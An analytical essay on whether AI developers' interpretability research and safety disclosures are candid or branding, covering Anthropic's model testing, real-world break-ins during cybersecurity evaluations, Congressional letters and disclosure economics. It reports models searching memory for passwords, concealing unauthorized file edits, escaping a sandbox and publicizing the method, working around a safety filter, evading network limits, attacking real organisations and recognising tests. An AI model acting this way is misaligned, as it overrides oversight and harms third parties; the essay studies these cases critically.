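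Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and judged it very likely to be among the most trustworthy systems available. It chose the level of safeguards based on the model's capabilities, mainly in areas such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Transformer agreed in *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* that the experiment did not suggest a secretly misaligned model. The decision to release looks reasonable if the previous model, Sonnet 4, was safe enough to sell, but comparing the two models can't establish that it was.

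The experiment did lead Anthropic to call for more realistic tests in later audits and to recommend that white-box audits become a standard part of testing before release.

### What Anthropic found inside Mythos Preview

For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic added a 24-hour testing period before most of its staff could use the model as an agent that could act on their computers. A team ran about a dozen kinds of check, including one on a version of the model whose awareness of being tested was suppressed. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead.

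The testing period missed the worst behaviour, which Anthropic noticed only after its staff had begun using the model. Some early versions searched a computer's memory for passwords they had not been given. Another, after finding a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, made sure that the changes would not appear in the project's history. In a test that asked one version to escape from a sealed-off computer and contact a researcher, it succeeded, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. (The researcher found out from an unexpected email while eating a sandwich in a park.)

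Anthropic gave several reasons for the failure. Its automated auditor, a model that runs invented scenarios with the model under test, struggled to imitate very long working sessions. Rare behaviour takes many transcripts to find, and only a small group could use the model during the 24 hours. These are problems with the situations the auditors created, and better interpretability tools would not have helped much if the dangerous behaviour never occurred while anyone was measuring.

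The tools were more useful afterwards, when researchers had transcripts to examine. Features related to concealment and strategic manipulation were active while the early versions hid what they had done. Anthropic wrote in its summary that these versions "were aware their actions were deceptive", even where their written reasoning left this unclear.

The detailed analysis is much more cautious than the summary. In one episode that the summary's statement appears to cover, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a command that would have given a program extra permissions. The model agreed that the filter was right, then tried to get the same result another way. Features for secrecy and policy violation were active, but sentences from an activation verbalizer suggested that the model considered its workaround legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of getting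 around a check, "but not that it [the model] thinks circumvention is wrong".

A feature's name can also give the wrong idea of what it does. When the researchers turned up a feature for "unsafe and risky code" in the password case, the model mostly stopped searching for passwords. The feature seems to have worked partly as a warning, so a developer that treated it as a cause of bad behaviour and turned it down might have made the model more reckless. Directions for feeling peaceful or relaxed, however, made destructive actions more likely, apparently because the model deliberated less.

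### A change in training

Mythos Preview's training is the clearest case of internal evidence changing a model. Anthropic chose features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and cheating, and regularly measured them on samples of the model's work. It flagged a transcript if one of these features was more active than in 99% of a comparison set. Another Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts and removed uninteresting ones, such as those where the model was only reading about deception. Researchers then read the most worrying cases.

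In one case, the model had to delete some files, but a bug left it without a tool for deleting them. It emptied the files instead, while a feature for guilt and shame was active. The solution worked, so training would have rewarded it. Anthropic worried that rewarding the model for something it represented as wrong could teach it to ignore other restrictions, much as training on insecure code had made GPT-4o behave worse in general.

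Anthropic says it sometimes fixed training problems that this monitoring found. It doesn't say in its account of the method how many it fixed, or whether the final model would have behaved differently without the fixes. Anthropic also says it never used the features directly as a training signal, a practice Amodei had recommended against when he compared interpretability to a hidden exam.

The most severe incidents all involved model versions that came before some of Anthropic's most effective changes to training. Anthropic made some of those changes in response to the incidents, which it had discovered by watching what the models did. So behavioural evidence may well have changed the final model more than evidence from the models' internals did.

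### How much the findings counted

Anthropic estimated that in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested. Given its other evidence, Anthropic judged this rate low enough to conclude that it had a reasonably complete understanding of how the model behaves in unusual cases. It didn't say in its summary what rate would have changed that conclusion, and it had no earlier figures for comparison because the method was new. Astral Codex Ten describes a different measurement in the same system card, made with a probe, that put awareness between 8% and 17%. The two figures may be compatible, but they show how much an estimate of "awareness" can depend on the method.

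The first core findings in Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview are that the model appeared to be the company's best-aligned so far, sometimes took worrying actions to get around obstacles, and was much better at getting around restrictions than earlier models. Testers could establish each of these findings mainly by watching the model work.

Anthropic did hold the model back, but over the risk of cyberattacks. In a reply that thezvi reprinted, Amodei wrote that the company had models of this class in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against such attacks. In the meantime it offered them to a limited group of partners for defensive work. He thought Anthropic had probably lost much of a lead of several months by waiting. This is good evidence that Anthropic will delay a profitable release for safety, but identifying this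 danger did not require interpretability.

In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Its interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware these actions were transgressive while taking them. Anthropic still released the model. A company could defend such a release because the behaviour was uncommon, but the internal finding made the behaviour look worse. Clearer instructions may help a model that breaks a rule by mistake, but they won't necessarily help if it already represents the action as forbidden.

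### The break-ins

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a model Anthropic used internally. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

Six days before the disclosure, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 cited the company's assessment that Claude Fable 5 posed "very low alignment risk". Fable 5 is the version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for general use. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", following a risk report the company published in August. The break-ins are probably the main reason for the change. The earlier finding that Mythos 5 knew when it was breaking rules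 had not prevented the "very low" rating.

Anthropic had given a general warning months before the disclosure, when it reported from its audits that Mythos Preview sometimes got around network restrictions during training to reach the internet. The model tried this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. Anthropic had also admitted that its automated audits were bad at imitating long sessions on computers connected to a network. A careful reader would have known that the models could do this sort of thing and that the audits might miss it, but not that a model had already attacked a real company.

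Test awareness may have had the opposite effect from the one feared in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, where the researchers worried that a model would behave well because it recognised a test. In a hacking exercise, the model's job is to attack, and it should stop if the target turns out to be real. If the models believed they were still in the exercise, that belief would have made them more dangerous. An audit of this problem would have to show a model both real-looking and artificial-looking targets and check whether its internal representations and actions distinguished them.

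Anthropic did change its tests after the incidents. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), it said it had added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, though it acknowledged that the testing still had limits. It based its main safety claim for Opus 5.5 on its automated behavioural audit, a set of thousands of simulated scenarios that it calls its most comprehensive alignment test. Opus 5.5 got the best score so far, which is encouraging, but the same kind of audit had failed to show how serious Mythos Preview's behaviour could be.

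### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI made a bigger decision than any of these when it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026. According to Reuters, which cited the *Wall Street Journal*, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This behavioural finding doesn't show whether OpenAI's researchers also examined the model's activations, or whether anything they found there affected the decision. OpenAI has methods for doing so, since its researchers had used a sparse autoencoder to find the "toxic persona" in GPT-4o.

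The case shows that a developer can stop a release without an explanation of the model's internals. If a model keeps exceeding its instructions, the developer has a good reason to wait, whether or not it knows the cause. Internal evidence would matter more for a model that passed every behavioural test, because it might then be the only evidence against release. A company would find it much harder to withhold that model, since customers and investors would see an apparently well-behaved product held back because researchers had given one of its internal features a worrying label.

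Google DeepMind has given outsiders less information, at least for Gemini 3 Pro. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi complained that Google's brief account of its tests repeatedly mentioned a test without giving the result. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 was about 150 pages long, though thezvi found several similar omissions in it. Outsiders can't tell from Google's short card whether the company looked inside the model or acted on what it found.

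### What outsiders can examine

Most outsiders have only the system card, so they can find weaknesses in its arguments but can't discover results that Anthropic left out. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique published on LessWrong, praises Anthropic's thoroughness but raises three objections. Monitoring the chain of thought misses reasoning that the model never writes down. Anthropic probably underestimates test awareness. And the models that grade Claude mostly come from the same family, so they may agree because they share its assumptions. The critique concludes that some of Anthropic's verdicts are too confident, but it doesn't conclude that the model is unsafe.

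Some outsiders test the models directly. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. METR had 10 business days of access through an API, which let its software send prompts to the model and receive answers. It used five tasks to judge whether the model could dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It did not assess whether the model was aligned or whether Anthropic was complying with its own policy. METR was not paid. It drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

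This did check one of Anthropic's claims, but not anything Anthropic had found inside the model. METR could not have repeated the Sonnet 4.5 experiment through an ordinary API, which doesn't give testers a model's activations. Readers who see "external evaluators" in a launch announcement could easily assume the evaluators checked more than this.

### METR's longer review

METR had much better access for a review it published on 5 November. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and says METR thought AI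 probably caused most of the acceleration.

METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other unpublished data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Only a reviewer with access to private documents can find this sort of problem. The understatement doesn't prove that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, because the effect of AI on research is hard to measure and was changing quickly.

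Six weeks before METR published its review, Anthropic wrote in the Opus 5.5 system card that its internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling of its pace, and that external testing was consistent with this. METR's later estimate doesn't strictly contradict that statement, since AI caused only part of the doubling it measured. But Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought from reading the review and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Longer access gave METR a more worrying picture than anyone had got from 10 days with an API.

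According to thezvi, METR agreed that the risk was low but had other objections to the risk report's methods. Those objections matter even if the conclusion is right, because Anthropic will probably use similar arguments for more dangerous models.

Readers can only partly check METR's work, because Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, along with the analysis of what might slow progress down. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the redactions made the review harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. The second reason is serious for anyone worried about the pace of AI, but both reasons leave Anthropic to decide what the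 public can read about the company.

McCandlish said METR had received benchmark scores for unreleased models, estimates of their progress, and interviews with researchers. His list may be incomplete, but nothing on it would let METR test an interpretability finding. To do that, a reviewer would need to record activations, choose which features to examine, and steer the model.

The embedded evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could measure how much worse a model behaves when its test awareness is suppressed, if their "employee-like access" includes the model's internals. McCandlish described the embedded evaluator programme as separate from METR's review. An evaluator could run this test on a current Claude model, setting the directions and steering strengths in advance, but would need permission to publish the result. Anthropic could reasonably object that describing how a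 model recognises tests would help others build models that evade them.

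## Does publishing bad news show that the research is not branding?

A company that cared only about its image could simply keep quiet about evidence that its model misleads people. Anthropic instead announced that Claude usually left a hint out of its written reasoning, and OpenAI told customers on release day that Astra was harder to monitor than the previous model. Defenders of the developers take such disclosures as evidence that the research is sincere.

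The defence is strongest for findings that need access to a model's internals. Anyone who can use Claude can run a hint test, so outsiders would probably have noticed the omissions eventually. But only Anthropic could have found out that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised a test without writing that it had. Anthropic could have withheld that result with little risk of exposure, but published it even though it weakened the company's own safety tests.

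### Candour as the brand

Erik Hoel recalls in The Intrinsic Perspective that when AI companies first warned about human extinction, people made a similar argument, that the warnings were bad for business and so must be honest. He thinks the warnings turned out to be "the best capital-raising tool ever", although he accepts that some of the people giving them also had ethical motives. Techzine, a technology news site, argues that if the fears behind Anthropic's call for the option to pause AI development are unfounded, they serve mostly to make the technology look powerful to the public and to investors.

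Neither critic shows that the warnings attracted investment. The models were improving quickly over the same years, which is reason enough to invest. The argument also fits some kinds of bad news much better than others. A warning that AI could kill everyone implies that AI is extremely capable, whereas a finding that Claude made up the value of a cosine and pretended to have calculated it only makes Claude look unreliable. The blackmail tests fall in between, since a model that plots against an engineer sounds both dangerous and clever.

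Anthropic has used candour in advertising, though. Arora (2026) describes a July 2026 campaign called "There's Hope in Hard Questions", which opens with a burning house, then shows surveillance cameras and rows of graves. Voices ask "Can AI be trusted?" and who will hit the brakes if someone needs to. The campaign hardly mentions Anthropic's products. Some viewers liked it, but many found it unsettling, and Sam Altman wrote that he had taken it for satire. Anthropic evidently thought openness about AI's dangers would improve its image, but it didn't do so with many viewers.

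Admitting ignorance can also help a company answer criticism. In October 2025, when critics called Claude politically biased, Amodei answered that models learn in ways people don't yet understand well and that developers never fully control a model's output. This is true, and interpretability researchers say the same, but it also gives a chief executive a convenient explanation when his product misbehaves.

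Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, is more concerned about which dangers the companies discuss. She told the Associated Press in *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) that talk of extinction takes attention away from present harms, such as the use of AI to kill people in war. Other experts in the article thought that the companies, shortly before selling shares, wanted public favour and a say in their own safety rules. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years. OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused the training of its most advanced models. OpenAI's answer is better because a pause delays products.

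### The regulatory capture charge

David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025). Regulatory capture means getting the government to make rules that serve a company's interests, usually at its competitors' expense.

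An essay by Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, prompted Sacks's attack (Axios' *New AI battle* (2025)). Clark had written that people were "growing extremely powerful systems that we do not fully understand". Interpretability findings could support that claim, but Sacks was not attacking a research paper. A critic who wanted to extend his charge to the research would need to show that Anthropic chose or timed its alarming findings to win particular rules.

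Clark called the accusation "perplexing". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy*, Amodei replied that SB 53, the Californian law the company had supported, covers only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This is a good reply to the claim that Anthropic wanted to crush startups, but a weaker one to the suspicion that it prefers rules it can easily meet, because a company that already publishes long safety reports loses little when the law starts to require them.

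Anthropic's warnings have also made it enemies. Semafor argued that the company had misjudged how to talk to the Trump administration, citing Amodei's prediction that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs. When Amodei called for regulation in September 2026, President Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax" (The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*). A capture strategy can fail, so the hostility doesn't prove that Anthropic never had one. But the company kept issuing warnings after seeing how the White House reacted in 2025. In August 2026, Amodei again defended talking about risks after an investor accused the company of wanting only itself and the government to control the most powerful AI (Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026)). This persistence is easier to explain if Amodei believes what he says.

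Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, took the same view of Clark and Amodei, writing that they "aren't faking it". He also quoted Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who agreed that the employees are sincere but accused Anthropic of "tractability washing", by which he seems to mean making the safety problem look solvable. In Shapira's view, a company full of worried people that builds AI anyway makes it seem acceptable for anybody to build it. An unflattering finding could also make the safety problem look solvable if it comes with a new method for detecting the fault, as several of Anthropic's have.

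### Confessing first

Psychologists have tested whether people and companies gain by revealing their own faults, which lawyers call "stealing thunder". Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle ran mock trials in 1993 in which jurors were kinder to a side that disclosed a damaging fact about itself than to one whose opponent disclosed it.

Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen tried the same thing in 2005 with a company in a crisis. People who heard the news from the company itself rated the company as more credible, and those who found it more credible tended to think the crisis was less serious. In an earlier experiment, Arpan and Donnyale Pompper found that journalists trusted a company more if it spoke first, but were also more interested in the story.

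The benefit may depend on the audience not noticing the tactic. Lara Dolnik, Trevor Case and Williams reported in 2003 that stealing thunder stopped working when the opposing lawyer pointed out the tactic to jurors. If that holds for companies, people like Hoel and Sacks reduce the benefit companies get from candour simply by calling it a strategy.

These experiments compare confessing first with being exposed by someone else. OpenAI faced roughly that choice with Astra, because the press had already reported on the model's design and outside testers could have measured how readable its reasoning was. Anthropic didn't face it with the activations of Opus 4.6, because nobody would have found out if it hadn't published. The experiments therefore give companies a selfish reason to publish faults mainly when those faults are likely to come out anyway.

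### Costly signals

A costly signal is an act that shows a quality because people without that quality would find the act too difficult or expensive. The economist Michael Spence gave the standard example in 1973. Suppose a degree teaches nothing useful, but able students find it easier to get. Employers can still treat it as evidence of ability, because less able students would find it too hard to be worth getting. If everyone found the degree equally hard, employers could not use it to judge ability.

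People often leave out this condition when they praise a company for an expensive act. In the reply to Nathan Calvin that thezvi reprinted, Amodei described the items on his list as "very costly to us commercially". He said that biologists joke about Claude's strict biological filters and that competitors use them to sell against Claude. The filters are quite a good signal, since a company that didn't care about bioweapons would have little reason to annoy biologists. For the company's reports and long model cards, he cited their detail and the effort they take. Effort is a weaker signal, because any rich company can pay people to write long documents. The reports and model cards are a strong signal only if a company with more to hide would not have dared to publish their contents.

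The people who write candid documents may not think those documents prove much about their employer. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, including the system card for Astra. He then resigned, saying that the companies building AI "aren't being nearly careful enough", according to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*.

### What silence gives away

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately worked out why a company might publish bad news even if it cared only about money. Imagine ten developers whose models have safety scores from 1 to 10, one at each score. Each can prove its score or say nothing, but can't lie. If all stay silent, customers assume an average score of 5.5, so everyone with a 6 or more has a reason to publish. Customers then know that the silent ones average 3, so the developers with 4 and 5 publish. The rest average 2, so the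 developer with a 3 publishes, followed by the one with a 2. Only the developer with a 1 stays silent, and customers can infer its score.

In this scenario, the developer with a score of 2 publishes only because silence would make it look worse, so publishing bad news is not evidence of virtue.

The argument requires customers to know that every developer has a score. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 what happens when they don't. Let scores be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let $q$ be the probability that a developer has measured its score. A silent developer may have no score, in which case its expected quality is 1/2, or it may be hiding a score below some cutoff $t$, in which case it averages $t/2$. The cutoff is the score at which publishing and silence look equally good:

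$$t = \frac{(1-q)\cdot\frac12 + q\,t\cdot\frac{t}{2}}{(1-q) + q\,t}$$

which gives

$$t = \frac{\sqrt{1-q}}{1+\sqrt{1-q}}$$

If customers are 99% sure that the developer has a score, the developer can hide only scores below about 0.09. If they are 75% sure, it can hide the bottom third. If they think the chance is only 19%, it can hide almost everything below average (the cutoff is 0.47), and staying silent hurts it very little.

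Interpretability is much closer to Dye's case than to Grossman's and Milgrom's. Customers know that a developer has measured how well its model writes code, so a missing benchmark score looks suspicious. But they don't know whether anyone has looked for a feature that is active when the model flatters people. A developer can also have an innocent reason for silence. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that if publishing helps competitors, a company may withhold even fairly good news, and outsiders then can't distinguish it from a company with something to hide.

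### How much one publication should change a reader's mind

Suppose a reader thinks a developer is equally likely to be candid or led by its image. A candid firm would publish a certain mildly awkward finding with probability 0.9, and an image-led firm would publish it with probability 0.6, because it makes the firm look open. If the developer publishes, the chance that it is candid becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = 60\%$$

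Now suppose the finding costs sales. Even a candid firm hesitates and publishes with probability 0.6, while an image-led firm does so with probability 0.1. Publication then raises the chance of candour to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 86\%$$

The candid firm is less likely to publish the costly finding than the awkward one, but the costly finding is much better evidence of candor because the candid firm is 6 times as likely as the other firm to publish it, compared with 1.5 times for the awkward finding.

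The same figures show what the reader should make of silence:

| Chance that the firm is candid | Awkward finding | Costly finding |
|---|---|---|
| After it publishes | 60% | 86% |
| After silence, if the reader knows the finding exists | 20% | 31% |
| After silence, if there was only a 10% chance of such a finding | 49% | 49% |

In the last row, silence barely changes the reader's estimate from 50%. This is the point Dye made, and it is why outsiders learn so little from what developers don't publish.

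Several small disclosures add little evidence beyond the first if they all result from the same policy. An image-led company that has decided openness is good for business will publish five awkward findings for the same reason, so the fifth adds almost nothing to the first. Only if the decisions were independent could the findings' ratios be multiplied, in which case five ratios of 1.5 would give about 7.6, stronger evidence than one damaging finding.

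Anthropic's hint study was probably little more than awkward for the company, since the press coverage was friendly. Disclosing hidden test awareness in Opus 4.6 was more damaging, though it also advertised a new method. OpenAI's disclosure about Astra could have cost it sales. But after the July attack on Hugging Face, even a company concerned mainly with its image might have been afraid to conceal the problem, so the disclosure is weaker evidence that the research is not branding.

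Even a high probability of candour answers only the charge of insincerity, and not the milder complaint about which results the company promotes.

### What developers are said to have held back

On 1 April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Current and former staff described a tougher review process and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. They said the company had become reluctant to release work that competitors could use or that made Gemini look bad compared with other models. One person said it had also stopped a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT, for fear of seeming to pick a fight.

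Google DeepMind replied that it was committed to advancing AI research and that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security weaknesses. Most of the reported restrictions have an ordinary commercial explanation: Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017 and watched other companies build products on it. Reluctance to publish unflattering comparisons with rivals is harder to explain that way. But Google DeepMind's interpretability team had published its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders only days earlier. Those results reflected badly on a research method, not on Gemini, so they don't contradict the staff's account, but they show that the company wasn't suppressing all negative results.

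*Wired* reported in December 2025, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become more reluctant to release economic research that drew attention to AI's harms, such as lost jobs. The sources said at least two members of the economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but that as a leading developer it had to build solutions as well as publish research. A spokesman said that the team does rigorous work that helps the public understand AI's effects, including possible disruption, and that OpenAI had expanded the team.

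OpenAI has also been slow to disclose incidents. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May and used it as a message board. Company officials had known for weeks and "kept it under wraps". The incident illustrates Dye's model, because OpenAI lost nothing by staying silent as long as nobody outside knew there was anything to disclose.

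None of these cases involves a suppressed interpretability result. They show that developers can have motives and procedures for holding research back, but the accounts come mostly from unnamed employees, who may have known only some of the facts.

### A comparison with medicine

The possible extent of selective publication is easiest to see in drug research, because regulators hold a list of the trials. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Erick Turner and colleagues, 2008) compared the US Food and Drug Administration's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what journals published about them.

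| The agency's judgement | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but by the agency's count 51% had. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the other trials or journals had rejected them. A 2017 Cochrane review found that studies of drugs and devices were about 27% more likely to report favourable results if the manufacturer had paid for them.

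It would be a mistake to apply these figures to interpretability. In a drug trial, bad news for the product is usually a dull result, since the drug did no better than a sugar pill. In interpretability, bad news for the model can be a triumph for the method. A researcher who finds a feature that is active while Claude deceives someone has an exciting paper, and one who searches for a month and finds nothing has very little to publish. Selective publication might therefore make models look worse than they are while making the methods look better than they are. That would fit the record fairly well. Developers have published plenty of alarming findings, but outsiders seldom hear how many prompts or features a team tried before it found them. (Lindsey and colleagues' admission that circuit tracing gave insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried is a welcome exception.)

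Turner and colleagues also had a complete list to check against. Nobody outside a developer has a comparable list for interpretability, so nobody can calculate the equivalent of the 94% and the 51%.

### The letter to Congress

The most revealing test of Anthropic's candour came after its models broke into real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), the company treated the break-ins as closer to operational failures than to misalignment because Claude had repeatedly written in its chain of thought that it was in a simulation.

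On 10 August, Casar (2026) and 21 other members of Congress sent Amodei 17 questions. The sixteenth said that Anthropic seemed to be relying on what the models had written, and cited the company's own hint study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, against doing so. It asked whether Anthropic had used probes or interpretability tools, or rerun the events with changes, to check that the models' stated belief was the real one. Anthropic's honesty in publishing the study had made this excellent question easier to ask. An unflattering paper can therefore harm its publisher more than a year later, in a dispute nobody foresaw.

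Anthropic answered on 24 August. Casar (2026) called the answer insufficient because the company had withheld the logs and mentioned follow-up experiments without giving their results. It also hadn't said how often in the past year its internally deployed models had acted outside their permitted environment. Outsiders can learn something from that omission, since they know the company has records to search. On the same day, Casar told OpenAI that its response to a similar letter was also insufficient, according to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

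Calvin said Anthropic had walked back the sentence in which it blamed the misconfiguration and not "misaligned goals". That sentence isn't among the passages Casar quoted from the August reply, and it may come from elsewhere in that reply or from another letter to Congress. Ethan Perez, an Anthropic researcher, reportedly called the sentence a mistake that didn't reflect the company's best understanding. Amodei agreed that it was one of several things that could have been handled better, and took responsibility.

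Anthropic's research gives a much less comfortable account. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) said the company was analysing the incidents in depth. In the resulting assessment, Anthropic concluded that its models had shown two kinds of misalignment: they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and they pursued their task recklessly. The company admitted that it had made overly strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own words. It also disclosed a fourth incident, found while collecting transcripts for METR, and released the full transcript of the worst incident.

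Interpretability played a small part in the correction. The more persuasive evidence came from rerunning Claude Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model admitted more often that it might do harm, but mostly attacked anyway, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Its activations "weakly suggested" that in some cases its statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. Anthropic published this weak evidence even though it went against the explanation that suited the company.

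The sentence in the letter may have been literally true, since Anthropic still says in its assessment that it found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task they were given. But a member of Congress who read that the incidents weren't evidence of "misaligned goals" would have had little reason to suspect that the models had explained away the signs that their targets were real. This fits the definition of greenwashing as selective disclosure, because Anthropic was more candid with readers of long technical reports than with the officials who might regulate it.

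The company now says it will regularly publish what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. If it publishes those criteria and lets an outside evaluator check its records against them, readers will be able to infer much more from the absence of a report.
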